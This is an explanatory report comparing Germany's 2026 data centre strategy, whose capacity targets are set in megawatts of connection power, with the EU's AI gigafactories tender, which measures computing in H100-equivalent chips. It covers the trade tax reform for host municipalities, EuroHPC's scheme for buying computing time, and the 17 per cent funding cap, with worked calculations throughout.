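# Germany's 2026 data centre strategy and the EU's AI gigafactories

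## What is being counted, and who decides

Germany's data centre strategy, published in March 2026, is the federal government's plan for expanding the country's computing infrastructure by 2030. It partly overlaps with the European Union's AI gigafactories project, which provides for up to seven very large AI computing centres. Private consortia would build and run the centres, and the EU and its member states would buy computing time from them. The EU opened the tender in July 2026, and Germany wants at least one of the seven. The two plans are hard to compare because Germany states its targets in megawatts of electrical power, the EU states its requirements mainly in chips, and no fixed rate converts one into the other.

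### Kinds of data centre

A data centre is a building or group of buildings full of computers that people use remotely. It needs a strong power connection, backup power, cooling and fast fibre lines. The federal government's *Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (2026) puts the number of German data centres above 100 kilowatts at about 2,000. Only around 100 exceed 5 megawatts (MW), but those hold 48 per cent of the capacity and account for most of the growth since 2010. The whole sector used about 21 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, roughly 4 per cent of German consumption.

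More than half of the German market is colocation. A colocation operator provides the space, power and cooling, and other firms install their own machines. A cloud company owns the machines and rents out computing by the hour. Cloud services use 49 per cent of German capacity, a share that overlaps with colocation because a cloud company can be a tenant in a colocation operator's building. The largest cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers.

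An AI centre differs from other data centres in that its servers use AI accelerators, chips that perform enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Most are graphics processors (GPUs), and the best-known maker is the American company Nvidia. In 2025, about 15 per cent of German data centre capacity, just under 500 MW, served either AI or scientific supercomputing. Germany had no large commercial data centre devoted to AI alone that year.

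AI factories and AI gigafactories have confusingly similar names, and both receive public support. An AI factory is a public supercomputing site with support services, mainly for researchers and smaller firms. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC, or EuroHPC JU in its own documents) is the EU body that buys supercomputers together with member countries. In April it reported that it oversees 19 AI factories (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Germany hosts two of them, JAIF and HammerHAI. An AI gigafactory is much larger and mainly commercial, with the public sector as one customer among others.

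### Why AI sites need so much power in one place

Training means building an AI model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its output improves. Inference means using the finished model, for instance to answer a question or check a part on a production line.

A big training run is a single job spread across thousands of chips that constantly swap interim results. Distance slows the swapping, so engineers pack the chips tightly, and Nvidia now sells its newest ones in cabinets of 72. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the rulebook for gigafactory bidders, lists the power draw of one recent chip, AMD's MI455X, as 2,500 watts. A cabinet with 72 of those chips would need 180 kilowatts for the chips alone, which is more than some of the 2,000 data centres in the German count have for all their computers.

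Training can go wherever electricity is cheap and plentiful, since no user is waiting for a reply. Some inference can also run far away, but a machine tool or a vehicle may need an answer within milliseconds. For such uses, the German government wants AI capacity spread widely across the country. Adding more chips to a few giant sites would not meet this need.

### Megawatts: the German measure

IT connection power is the electrical power available to the computers in a data centre. Germany had 2,980 MW of it in 2025. The government wants to at least double that figure by 2030 and at least quadruple the part that serves AI.

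The 2,980 MW figure is a maximum. If the computers had drawn all of it throughout 2025, they would have used about 26 terawatt-hours. The sector used about 21, including cooling and other overheads. German data centres draw on average 1.43 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers, so the computers probably used a little over half of the power available to them. This estimate is rough, but it shows that if a country doubled its connection power, its actual computing could rise by a larger or smaller factor.

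In the summer of 2026, members of parliament from the Left Party raised a related objection. They said connection power shows only how much electricity is available, and asked whether the government had any other measure of computing capacity. The Bundesregierung's reply, *Monitoring des Ausbaus von Rechenkapazität* (2026), offered none. The government wrote that it had deliberately chosen connection power because it has become the international standard and allows the best comparison. That is a reasonable defence for ranking Germany against France or Ireland, but a much weaker one for working out how much computing German users will have in 2030.

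The German government plans to update the strategy every twelve months and report on its individual measures, but it has put off the first numerical check of the targets until the end of the current parliamentary term. It also has no complete list of data centres under construction or in planning, since most are private projects.

The AI figure is less certain than the total. The 500 MW is an estimate by the Borderstep Institute, a German research institute, of the capacity in use for AI or supercomputing. The consultancy Deloitte counted data centres that could in principle run AI and arrived at 1.6 gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW) for the same year. Quadrupling AI capacity would therefore mean reaching 2 GW by Borderstep's count but 6.4 GW by Deloitte's. The government uses Borderstep's, but whether Germany appears ahead of or behind its AI target depends on which count is used.

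### Chips: the European measure

EuroHPC converts every chip model into H100 equivalents instead of counting individual chips, because a chip from 2026 does several times the work of one from 2022. The H100 is an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022 that became the standard for AI work. Any other chip's score is its performance divided by that of the H100.

The calculation runs as follows. AI chips can work with numbers of different precision, from 32 bits down to 4; fewer bits mean faster but coarser arithmetic. For each precision, EuroHPC takes the chip's arithmetic speed, C, and the speed at which its memory could keep that arithmetic supplied, M, and combines them:

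P = 1 / (1/M + 1/C)

P is always below the smaller of the two speeds, so a chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory can't score well. EuroHPC then adds up the results with fixed weights: 5 per cent for 32-bit numbers, 35 per cent for 16-bit, 37.5 per cent for 8-bit and 22.5 per cent for 4-bit. The H100's total is 501.08, which EuroHPC sets equal to 1. On that scale, Nvidia's B200 scores 3.20, AMD's MI455X 6.80 and Nvidia's Rubin 7.27.

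Those weights somewhat favour new chips. The H100 has no hardware for 4-bit arithmetic and scores zero for it, so part of the newer chips' lead comes from arithmetic that not every user wants. A laboratory that trains its models with 16-bit numbers would see a smaller gain than the difference in scores.

Now take one megawatt and spend all of it on chips, ignoring everything else in the building. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so the megawatt runs about 1,430 of them, or 1,430 H100 equivalents. The same megawatt runs only 400 MI455X chips. But each counts for 6.80, which makes 2,720 H100 equivalents. Computing per megawatt has nearly doubled between a chip from 2022 and one from 2026, an average gain of about 17 per cent a year. (Computing per *chip* has risen almost sevenfold, which sounds far more impressive, but the new chip also uses more than three times the power.)

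So if Germany meets its target of doubling its data centre megawatts by 2030, its computing power would well over double, provided operators fill the new halls with new chips and keep replacing the old ones.

A finished gigafactory must reach at least 75,000 H100 equivalents in Lot 1 of the tender, for medium-scale sites, or 100,000 in Lot 2, for large-scale ones. EuroHPC derived these thresholds from JUPITER, the German supercomputer that is the most powerful of the AI factories, at around 24,000 H100 equivalents. A gigafactory must have three to four times its computing power. A consortium could meet the Lot 1 minimum with some 11,000 MI455X chips, which would draw about 28 MW, although news reports often give the minimum as "75,000 chips". Each new generation of chips will reduce the number needed.

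EuroHPC also asks that a finished site support at least 120 MW of electrical power in Lot 1 and 150 MW in Lot 2. That is far more than 11,000 chips need, even with a generous allowance for the processors, storage and networking around them. In France, the AION consortium, which the cloud company Scaleway supports, aims for more than 288,000 H100 equivalents in around 200 MW, according to a report on the financial news site BeBeez. At that ratio, 75,000 H100 equivalents would need about 52 MW. AION's figures are a bidder's targets, and the finished site may not meet them. Still, they suggest that the power requirement, more than the chip count, will determine a gigafactory's physical size, unless bidders use their right to argue for a lower figure.

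A 150 MW site would supply a tenth of the 1,500 MW that Germany must add to meet its target of quadrupling AI capacity from Borderstep's baseline.

### Who decides what

The German government set the targets but controls only some of the things they depend on. With parliament's consent, it shapes tax and energy law. For example, companies can write off new equipment faster if they buy it between July 2025 and the end of 2027, and federal law requires data centre operators to match all their electricity use with renewable power from January 2027. But network operators allocate grid connections, and the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator, designs the system of network charges.

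The 16 states and the municipalities mostly control land and permits. They apply the planning and building rules, and the federal government describes them as primarily responsible for decisions about sites. The federal government can amend federal planning law or publish guidance, but it can't make a town council willing to host a data centre.

The European Commission is the third decision-maker. EU law generally forbids state aid, which is public support that favours particular companies or industries, unless the Commission approves it, so Germany is constrained even when it wants to spend its own money. Energy-intensive industries can recover part of the carbon costs in their electricity price only if the Commission recognises their sector as eligible. Data centres did not qualify when the strategy appeared, and the German government was lobbying the Commission to include them.

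EuroHPC runs the joint purchase of computing time from the gigafactories. A Council regulation of January 2026 extended its mandate to cover them. In the tender, it acts as agent for the national authorities that want to buy alongside the EU. It publishes the call and has independent experts assess the bids. Its Governing Board then ranks the winners, and EuroHPC signs the contracts for all the buyers. Eighteen member states, including Germany, had signed the joint purchasing agreement by the time the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, published *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*.

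National governments still have a strong influence over this. For every euro the EU puts into a gigafactory, participating states must put in at least one more, and the host state is the obvious one to pay. Under guidance that EuroHPC JU wrote before the tender opened, a state that promises this money owes nothing if no site in the country wins, though it may choose to support a winner elsewhere. The German government has said that it will buy a guaranteed amount of computing time if a German bid succeeds. The timetable also depends on national budgets. In November 2026, EuroHPC JU gave bidders in Lot 1 two more months because member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and commit the money, according to its tender page, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

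### Chronology

The latest deadlines come from the tender page as it stood on 24 November 2026. The original deadline comes from EuroHPC JU's press release *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), and the October change from Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Heise online's *Billion-euro project for AI gigafactory of German tech companies failed for now* is the source for the first round of applications in 2025.

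- 9 April 2025: Germany's conservatives and Social Democrats present their coalition agreement.
- 9 April 2025: The European Commission publishes the AI Continent Action Plan.
- 20 June 2025: The EU's deadline for initial gigafactory applications passes.
- 16 January 2026: Council Regulation 2026/150 adds gigafactories to EuroHPC's mandate.
- 18 March 2026: The German government presents its data centre strategy.
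- 30 July 2026: EuroHPC launches the gigafactory tender, with bids due on 12 November.
- 22 October 2026: Economía Digital reports a new deadline of 3 December.
- 5 November 2026: EuroHPC moves the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027.
- 3 December 2026: Scheduled deadline for Lot 2 bids.

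## The German government's plan to make private building easier

The German government is relying on private companies to build most of the missing data centres. It assumes that they already want to build in Germany and will do so once public obstacles are removed. In the strategy, the government says it aims to create conditions under which investors can add computing capacity as fast as demand grows.

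A good argument for this approach is that nobody knows how much computing German companies will want in 2030. In the strategy, the government cites forecasts that AI demand could triple in five years, but notes that the forecasters give few details of their assumptions. If the demand never comes, investors bear most of the loss on a private data centre, whereas taxpayers would own the empty building if the state had built it.

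Companies also can't remove the obstacles themselves, even with more money. An operator can raise capital, order chips and hire builders, but it can't grant its own building permit or grid connection. The government lists scarce grid capacity, high electricity prices, a shortage of suitable land and slow permits among Germany's weaknesses. A subsidy could help with electricity prices but would do little about the others; a subsidised company would, for example, still wait in the same queue for a grid connection as everyone else.

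And Germany starts from a decent position. It is the largest data centre market in Europe, it has the important DE-CIX internet exchange in Frankfurt, and its capacity has more than doubled since 2010. Relative to the size of its economy, though, it is only mid-table in Europe, behind the Netherlands, Sweden and Ireland. That is roughly what one would expect of an attractive location that something is holding back. (It is also what one would expect of a country whose companies are slow to buy cloud services, so the comparison can't settle the matter.)

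This approach is in some tension with the targets. If capacity should follow demand, the purpose of a fixed target for 2030 is unclear, since doubling capacity could turn out to be too much or too little. The targets make most sense as the government's estimate of future demand, published so that network operators, municipalities and investors can plan around it. In that case, it matters how they compare with other estimates.

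### The targets and the forecast

Doubling Germany's 2025 data centre capacity of 2,980 MW to 5,960 MW by 2030 would require growth of 15 per cent a year. Between 2010 and 2025, capacity grew by only about 5 per cent a year, so the last doubling took nearly fifteen years. Growth at large sites has been closer to the required rate. Capacity in centres above 5 MW has grown almost fivefold since 2010, or about 11 per cent a year.

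Quadrupling AI and high-performance computing capacity from just under 500 MW to about 2 GW requires growth of 32 per cent a year.

The starting figure for AI capacity is slightly uncertain. The government puts it at 15 per cent of the total, or 447 MW, while Bitkom, the German digital industry association, puts it at 530 MW. Quadrupling these figures gives a target of 1.8 to 2.1 GW, which is a tolerable range. Deloitte's much higher figure of 1.6 GW also includes halls that Borderstep leaves out, which have enough power and cooling for AI chips but are full of ordinary servers.

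Borderstep also forecasts a total of 5,000 MW by 2030, with 40 per cent of that suitable for AI and high-performance computing. The government cites this forecast in the strategy, and the table compares it with the targets. The last row shows the total minus AI capacity.

| IT connection power | 2025 | Forecast for 2030 | Target for 2030 | Target minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 2,980 MW | 5,000 MW | 5,960 MW | 960 MW |
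| AI and high-performance computing | about 500 MW | about 2,000 MW | about 2,000 MW | about 0 |
| Everything else | about 2,480 MW | about 3,000 MW | about 3,960 MW | about 960 MW |

The overall target is fairly ambitious. Germany would have to add 2,980 MW in five years, nearly 50% more than the 2,020 MW that Borderstep expects. The AI target is roughly what Borderstep already expected.

The last row is odd because, if Germany met both targets exactly, the whole extra gigawatt would be ordinary capacity for websites, databases and office software. That part of the market would have to grow by about 1,480 MW, almost three times what Borderstep expects, even though the government justifies the strategy largely by the needs of AI. Presumably the government doesn't want this. Both targets are minimums, and a more natural reading is that AI capacity will exceed its target. But then 2 GW understates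 the government's ambition for AI, and the strategy contains no other figure for it.

Borderstep's forecast of 5 GW may already assume that Germany will speed up permits and grid connections. If so, the government has to work hard just to make the forecast come true, which would be a fair defence of its targets. This is hard to check from the strategy, which gives the forecast without the assumptions behind it. The government uses the figure simply as evidence that Germany needs much more capacity.

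The reply also means that hitting the AI target of 2 GW in 2030 would be weak evidence that the government's measures had worked. The market would have got there without the strategy if the forecast assumed no reforms, whereas the strategy may have been essential if the forecast did assume them, and the result would look the same either way. The overall target is a better test because it lies well above the forecast.

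The strategy's 2025 figure refers to centres that operators *use* for AI or high-performance computing, while its 2030 forecast refers to centres that they *can use* for it. If that difference is deliberate, some of the forecast 2 GW could be AI-ready space with ordinary servers in it. Reaching 2 GW of actual use would then be harder than the forecast implies.

The government's electricity estimate doesn't match the overall target either. In its July 2026 answer to the Left Party's questions, the government put data centre consumption at 21.3 terawatt-hours in 2025 and expected 31 in 2030. That is an increase of 46 per cent, while connection power is supposed to double. If the new centres used their connections as heavily as the existing ones do, consumption would reach about 43 terawatt-hours. Better cooling could close part of the gap. But even if average consumption fell from 1.43 units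 of electricity per unit used for computing to 1.2, a large improvement, the total would still be around 36 terawatt-hours.

The simpler explanation for why the estimate of 31 terawatt-hours doesn't fit the government's target is that it comes from an expert report of January 2025, fourteen months older than the strategy, and the government hasn't updated it. Another possibility is that many of the new data halls will be half empty in 2030.

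### What the 28 measures consist of

The strategy contains 28 measures: 10 on energy and sustainability, 6 on sites and land, and 12 on technology and sovereignty. In most of them, the government only commits to preparing a change or persuading someone else to make one.

The government promises, for instance, to propose new ways of allocating scarce grid connection capacity. It will also develop a concept for preferred building areas, write guidance on land for municipalities, and review existing permit procedures with operators to find ways to speed them up. Five measures mainly involve pressing for EU decisions on matters ranging from efficiency ratings to public procurement. A few continue existing policies, such as the federal grant that lowers network charges for all electricity users.

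The firmest commitments are in technology. The government will support a bid for at least one AI gigafactory, hold a tender for a cloud platform on which public authorities can run AI, and pay for research into more sustainable data centres. Of these, only the gigafactory has much to do with making private building easier. Most of the 12 technology measures concern research, public administration or European industrial projects. The argument about obstacles to private building depends on the other 16 measures, many of which the federal government can't decide alone.

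This preparation has some value, because the government doesn't issue the permits itself and has to find out from those who do where the delays arise. A badly drafted law could also make things worse. The government wants to start every measure within twelve months, by March 2027, and finish as many as it sensibly can in that time. It will add further measures to the annual updates once those measures are ready to carry out.

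My worry, if a report could have one, would be about the calendar.

The 2030 date leaves little time for measures that begin as reviews. If a review in 2026 leads to a law in 2027, a company that waited for the law has about three years to plan, build and connect its data centre.

### What the federal government pays for

Every measure that needs extra federal money depends on the annual budget negotiations, and the sums so far are small. In July 2026 the federal government told parliament that it had no programme specifically to subsidise private data centres through the budget or the tax system. No company had received federal money to build or expand one since the government took office.

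The budget contains one related item, up to €5 million in 2026 for a European project called IPCEI-CIC. The government's draft for 2027 raises this to €80 million, which parliament could still change. An IPCEI, or important project of common European interest, is a scheme through which several EU countries jointly support an industrial project under special state aid rules. This one aims to link computing sites across Europe and add small ones close to users. It doesn't fund the large centres that would account for most of a doubling.

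Private operators benefit from tax relief open to companies in general. They can write off new equipment faster, and the corporate tax rate will fall by one percentage point a year from 2028, from 15 per cent to 10, reaching 12 per cent in 2030. The main exception to the government's hands-off approach is its promise to buy computing time from a German gigafactory.

The lack of subsidies is consistent with the government's view that companies are held back by queues and permits, which subsidies would not fix. But electricity is the largest operating cost of a data centre, and the government notes in the strategy that companies put energy-hungry AI training where power is cheap. If electricity prices matter more to companies than queues and permits, the present measures offer them little.

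### A larger tax share for host municipalities

In March 2026 the government promised only to examine a change to the trade tax, but by September it had sent a bill to parliament.

The trade tax (Gewerbesteuer) is a tax on business profits and an important source of income for German municipalities. When a company has sites in several municipalities, the authorities divide the tax base among them according to the wages it pays at each site. Where the company earns its profit makes no difference, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, parliament's research service. The split is meant to compensate municipalities for the burdens businesses place on them. Wages are a reasonable measure of those burdens for a factory or an office, but a poor one for a data centre, which uses a lot of land and power and employs few people.

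The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Einkommensteuerreformgesetzes 2027* (2026), a bill mostly about income tax, contains a different rule for companies that only run data centres. Wages would determine one tenth of the split, and each site's electrical connection power, excluding backup connections, would determine the other nine tenths.

A hypothetical company has its head office and a 40 MW data centre in a city, and a 160 MW data centre in a village. It pays 90 per cent of its wages in the city and 10 per cent in the village. Both places apply the same tax rate, and the company owes €10 million in trade tax a year.

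Under the present rule, the village gets 10 per cent, or €1 million, although it hosts four fifths of the capacity. Under the new one, its share would be:

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 80% = 73%

The village would receive €7.3 million, and the city's income would drop from €9 million to €2.7 million. The company would pay the same as before. (If the village charged a lower rate than the city, the company would even save money.)

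So the change costs the federal government nothing and moves money from one municipality to another. But the government expects the bill's other provisions, including its income tax changes, to reduce municipalities' combined revenue by about €900 million a year from 2028.

Not all host municipalities will gain. eco, the association of the German internet industry, points out that the rule covers only companies whose sole purpose is to run data centres. A bank or carmaker with its own data centres would stay under the old rule. So might a cloud company that also sells software, unless it puts its data centres into a separate firm. The new rule also makes no difference if all of an operator's sites are in one municipality, because there is nothing to divide.

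Another problem is that the faster write-offs for a new data centre's expensive equipment reduce its owner's taxable profit most in the first years. A village's 73 per cent share could therefore be worth very little while its residents are living next to the building site.

For reasons like this, municipal representatives want more. The municipal association DStGB (2026) called the new split only one building block and asked the federal and state governments to examine direct payments like those for wind and solar power. The Greens in the state of Brandenburg have proposed a version of this, in which operators would pay €10,000 a year per megawatt of connection power wherever the new split doesn't apply (Lübcke, 2026). For the 160 MW centre in the example, that would come to €1.6 million, much less than the €7.3 million, but the payment wouldn't depend on profit.

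The industry has fewer complaints, unsurprisingly, since the rule mostly redistributes tax that operators pay anyway. eco and Bitkom both welcome it in principle, and Bitkom hopes it will make municipalities more willing to accept data centres. However, Bitkom's *Referentenentwurf eines EStReformG 2027* (2026) objects to the draft's yardstick, which was the maximum power that an operator has agreed with its electricity network or supplier, whether or not it uses that power. An operator might reserve 1 GW for a site where it has built only 250 MW, with the remaining stages many years away.

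Suppose the same operator also has a finished 250 MW centre elsewhere. The unfinished site would account for 80 per cent of the total if measured by reserved power, but only half if measured by existing computing capacity. Bitkom therefore wants to use the rated IT load, which is the maximum load of servers, storage and network equipment that a centre can support. EU law already defines it, and operators usually have to state it in their permit applications.

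The data centre operator Yorizon proposes another option in its entry in parliament's lobby register, *Zerlegung der Gewerbesteuer gemäß § 33 GewStG* (2026). It wants nine tenths of the trade tax split to be based on actual electricity use, under an existing hardship clause in the trade tax law.

Bitkom's measure better reflects where an operator does business and is closer to the one the government uses for its own capacity targets. But a municipality bears some of the burden as soon as it sets aside land and grid capacity for a 1 GW site, and the split is meant to compensate for burdens. The government kept connection power in the bill.

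The leaders of the governing parties agreed on the idea on 2 July 2026. The cabinet approved the bill on 2 September, and by the end of the month it was before the Bundestag, the lower house (Leersch, 2026, *Steuerreform mit Entlastung von zehn Milliarden Euro*). In October, the Bundesrat, which represents the states and has to consent, asked for changes, mainly to the taxation of wage supplements (Leersch, 2026, *Bundesrat verlangt Änderungen bei Zuschlagsbesteuerung*). On 2 December, the Christian Democratic politician Thomas Jarzombek still described the larger municipal share as a change to come (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026, *Kommunen sollen an Steuern von Rechenzentren verdienen*). Under the bill, the new split would first apply to the 2027 tax year.

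heise online's *Steuer-Coup gegen Bürgerproteste* (2026) describes the reform as an attempt to reduce local resistance, but it is uncertain whether the money will do that. Several million euros a year may well change the mind of a council that needs to balance its budget. Residents who object to the noise or the loss of farmland have less reason to change theirs, unless they can see what the council does with the money.

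### Checking progress

The yearly updates will show whether the government has held its dialogues and presented its proposals, but not how many megawatts companies have added. To give the measures time to work, the government will first check progress against the targets at the end of the legislative term, which would normally be in early 2029.

At the end of 2028, Germany would have about 4.5 GW if capacity grew steadily by 15 per cent a year, and about 4.1 GW if it were on course for Borderstep's 5 GW. A careful count could detect the difference, although data centres open in large blocks and one delayed campus could obscure it. But a shortfall discovered in early 2029 would leave less than two years to correct it, and new sites would hardly be ready in time.

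The government, or anyone else, could check progress earlier by comparing Borderstep's next market studies with the path to the target, which is about 3.4 GW for 2026 and 3.9 GW for 2027. Borderstep published such studies in both 2024 and 2025. Bitkom commissioned the calculations behind the government's figures, so they come from the industry that the strategy is meant to help. The figures may still be right, but this is a reason to check them against a second source.

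An independent count would be difficult because the government has no complete list of projects and has details of some only in confidence. The Left Party also objected to a pending amendment to the energy efficiency law that would let operators withhold some of the data they now have to publish. The government replied that EU law allows this exception to protect trade secrets.

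## The EU's plan to buy computing time from AI gigafactories

The German government assumes that companies already want to build data centres and that the state mainly has to remove obstacles. The European Commission and EuroHPC, however, think that European companies would build the largest AI sites but can't finance them alone, because the sites cost too much and their future income is too uncertain.

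EuroHPC JU estimates that one gigafactory costs at least €4–5 billion. The owner has to buy thousands of chips before the first customer pays anything, and the chips lose value whenever a better generation comes out. A member state that financed a site alone would carry the same risk and would also need the Commission's approval for state aid. Under the EU's plan, public buyers therefore commit in advance to buying several years of computing time. The consortium can show that contract to banks and investors, who put up the rest of the money. EuroHPC JU calls the public side an anchor customer and expects the arrangement to bring in more than €20 billion of private investment.

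The argument makes sense for companies that have to borrow. American hyperscalers build sites of this size without a promise of public purchases, but they can draw on large profits from other businesses. How much the promise helps depends on how large the purchases are compared with the cost of a site and how firmly the public buyers have committed to them. The EU's offer is weaker on both counts than the headline figure of €10 billion in public money suggests.

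There is some evidence of private interest. In September 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen described the private sector's response as "overwhelming", in a speech that the think tank Open Future quotes in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). But at that point companies had only had to express interest, and the tender is the first time they have to commit money.

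### The AI factories

EuroHPC's 19 AI factories are in 16 countries. The network also has 13 antennas, which are partner sites that connect local users to an AI factory elsewhere. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a set of slides for prospective bidders, gives the investment in the whole network as €2.6 billion, which is less than a single gigafactory would cost.

The AI factories serve users who could not easily pay for computing on this scale. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026), most EuroHPC supercomputers are primarily for publicly funded research, public authorities, and innovation by small and young companies. AI factory staff also give small firms free, tailored support. The factories are not intended for users such as a large carmaker that wants to run a commercial AI service around the clock.

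Germany's two AI factories are in Jülich and Stuttgart. The JUPITER AI Factory (JAIF) belongs to the research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich, and its users work on the JUPITER supercomputer. JUPITER is in operation and was among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers in November, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart leads HammerHAI, which concentrates on engineering and manufacturing. EuroHPC selected HammerHAI in December 2024 based on a plan for a new supercomputer designed for AI. The centre also has Hunter, a general scientific machine that it put into service in January 2025.

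The Council of the European Union justified the gigafactories by arguing that even the best AI factories in this network can develop mainly mid-range AI models. It said the next generation of leading models would need three to four times as many chips, but gave no calculation to support this.

An AI factory may grow into a gigafactory. Jülich could in principle do this, but the EU money that JUPITER has already received would count towards the EU's maximum contribution. A consortium would have to pay for the rest of the expansion and all the running costs.

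### Two sizes and two phases

EuroHPC divided the tender into two lots and each lot into two phases. It gave the main figures in preliminary slides in June and kept them in the July tender documents.

| Per site | Lot 1, medium-scale | Lot 2, large-scale |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Minimum in phase 1 (H100 equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum in phase 2 (H100 equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
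| Power in phase 1, as a guide | 15–30 MW | 20–50 MW |
| Power in phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU purchases in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU purchases in phase 2, at most | €400 million | €800 million |

The phase 2 chip figures are totals that include the chips from phase 1. Press reports sometimes treat the lots as one. For example, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) gives at least 100,000 chips for every site, which is true only of Lot 2.

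In phase 1, a winning consortium first has up to 18 months from signing the contract to build the site, install the first chips and pass a technical audit. The public buyers pay nothing until then. Once the site opens, they pay in instalments over five years for the computing time they receive. If EuroHPC signs the Lot 1 contracts in mid-2027, a few months after the bids are due, those sites must open by the end of 2028 and the phase 1 payments run until late 2033.

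Phase 2 has no set start date. It begins when the EU has money for it, and the consortium then has up to 12 months to expand the site to its full size.

A site that stops after phase 1 is not a gigafactory by the EU's definition. With 25,000 H100 equivalents, a Lot 1 site would be about as powerful as JUPITER, and a Lot 2 site would be less than twice as powerful. Seven such sites would still add a lot to Europe's public computing. But the EU has justified the scheme by saying Europe needs sites several times larger than JUPITER, and it has not yet secured the money for those.

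A bid can also combine sites in several countries, as long as one site reaches 75,000 H100 equivalents. If the others are smaller, EuroHPC divides the EU money in proportion to each site's number of chips. In its example, a Lot 2 consortium has 40,000 chips in one country and 10,000 comparable ones in another, so the first site gets €160 million of the €200 million and the second gets €40 million. A smaller German site could therefore receive EU money as part of a gigafactory whose main site is in another country.

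### Why EuroHPC chose purchases over grants

The regulation allows two kinds of EU support. The EU can pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, in which case EuroHPC owns the corresponding share of the machines for at least five years. Or it can promise to buy computing time worth up to 17 per cent of that cost.

In a list of questions and answers from before the tender, EuroHPC JU said it planned to let each consortium choose between an upfront grant and purchases of computing time. In the tender documents, it offers only periodic payments for computing time. Open Future describes the support the same way in *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026).

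Purchases are safer for taxpayers than grants because public buyers don't pay until the site opens, even if it opens late. If a consortium goes bankrupt during construction, the buyers lose nothing, whereas a grant might leave them owning part of an unfinished computer.

The same sum is worth less to the consortium when it arrives later. If the consortium's investors expect a return of 10 per cent a year, €100 million in EU payments for computing time, spread equally over five years and starting 18 months after signature, is worth about €69 million on the day of signature. EuroHPC originally planned to cover the consortium's cost of capital by setting the value of the purchases higher than the equivalent grant. In the final tender, it limits the purchases themselves to 17 per cent.

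Unlike a grant, a purchase also requires the consortium to give something of equal value in return. If the public buyers pay the market price, the consortium gains a reliable customer but no subsidy. EuroHPC wants to pay less, so it tells bidders to offer the discounts that large, long-term customers usually get, and it gives cheaper bids a higher score. The case for the scheme therefore depends almost entirely on how much investors value certainty.

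The joint purchase also has a legal advantage. State aid rules apply to support attributable to a member state, and EuroHPC's early guidance gave member states no part in evaluating or selecting bids, partly so that the support would not be attributed to them. Germany can therefore match the EU's money more easily than it could pay the same sum to a data centre of its own choice. If Germany pays more than the EU in return for extra computing time, state aid rules apply to the excess.

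The separation is incomplete because member states sit on the Governing Board that approves the winners. A decision needs the support of the Commission and of at least 55 per cent of the participating EU countries, representing at least 65 per cent of their population. The Commission can therefore block a result by itself, but Germany can't because it has less than a fifth of the EU's population.

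### What the public buyers get

EuroHPC divides the services it plans to buy into three layers. Layer 1 is managed access to the machines, for experts who bring their own software. Layer 2 adds ready-made tools for building and training models. Layer 3 consists of finished AI models and services, such as document analysis or translation, that a town hall or small company can use without AI specialists.

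In the first contract, half of the computing time in Lot 1 goes to Layer 3 and half to the other two layers. In Lot 2, Layer 3 gets 40 per cent. EuroHPC can shift these shares by up to 10 per cent at the start and more freely in later contracts.

The EU and the host state each receive computing time in proportion to what they pay. Much of the EU's share is free for users. The Council of the European Union guarantees free access for public bodies, companies working on certain EU-funded research projects, and small and growing companies that use it for their own innovation. EuroHPC can also give free time to European projects that develop leading AI models and make them openly available. It would choose these projects through an EU-wide competition.

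A project of that kind needs most of a site at once, but the public buyers will have only a share. If their share were a sixth, they could in theory exchange it for use of the whole site for two months a year. But the consortium only has to make its best efforts to provide such a block, by mutual agreement, and its commercial customers will want the same chips. This commitment is surprisingly weak for a scheme justified mainly by the training of very large models.

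The public buyers also need some protection against paying 2026 prices for 2030 computing. Bidders therefore state a price only for the chips of phase 1. EuroHPC divides it by the chip's performance score, so that the price refers to a unit of computing instead of a particular chip. For phase 2, it updates that price with a formula:

new price = 0.8 × old price × inflation × change in computing prices + 0.2 × old price

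The price formula measures inflation using an average of producer prices for electronics and energy, and changes in computing prices using what cloud companies charge for three types of AI chip. If inflation is 10 per cent and the rental price of computing falls by 40 per cent, the new price is 0.8 × 1.1 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.728 of the old one. The public buyers would save 27 per cent, compared with the 40 per cent fall in the market price. They are better protected if computing prices rise, because EuroHPC says the price per unit of computing must not exceed the original price.

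### The 17 per cent limit

The EU pays the lower of two amounts: the fixed sum for a site or 17 per cent of the cost of its computing equipment. With matching money from member states, the purchases can reach about a third of that cost.

That equipment includes chips, storage, networking, racks, the computers' own cooling, and the necessary software. It doesn't include the building, land preparation, general utilities or running costs. The consortium has to cover these, and they are considerable for a data centre.

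The public buyers' share of a site's income will therefore be well below a third. Suppose a site has to earn twice the cost of its equipment over five years to cover the equipment and all other expenses, including electricity and interest. Public purchases worth 34 per cent of the equipment's cost would then provide 17 per cent of that income, and the other 83 per cent would have to come from customers who have made no promise to EuroHPC. An anchor customer of this size is useful to a bank, but the bank would also want to know about the other customers.

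The 17 per cent limit also makes it hard to claim the full sums. A Lot 1 consortium could meet the phase 1 minimum of 25,000 H100 equivalents with about 3,700 of AMD's MI455X chips. If each chip cost an illustrative €80,000, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, the equipment would cost about €294 million. The EU would then pay at most 17 per cent of that, or about €50 million, which is half of the €100 million it has set aside for the site.

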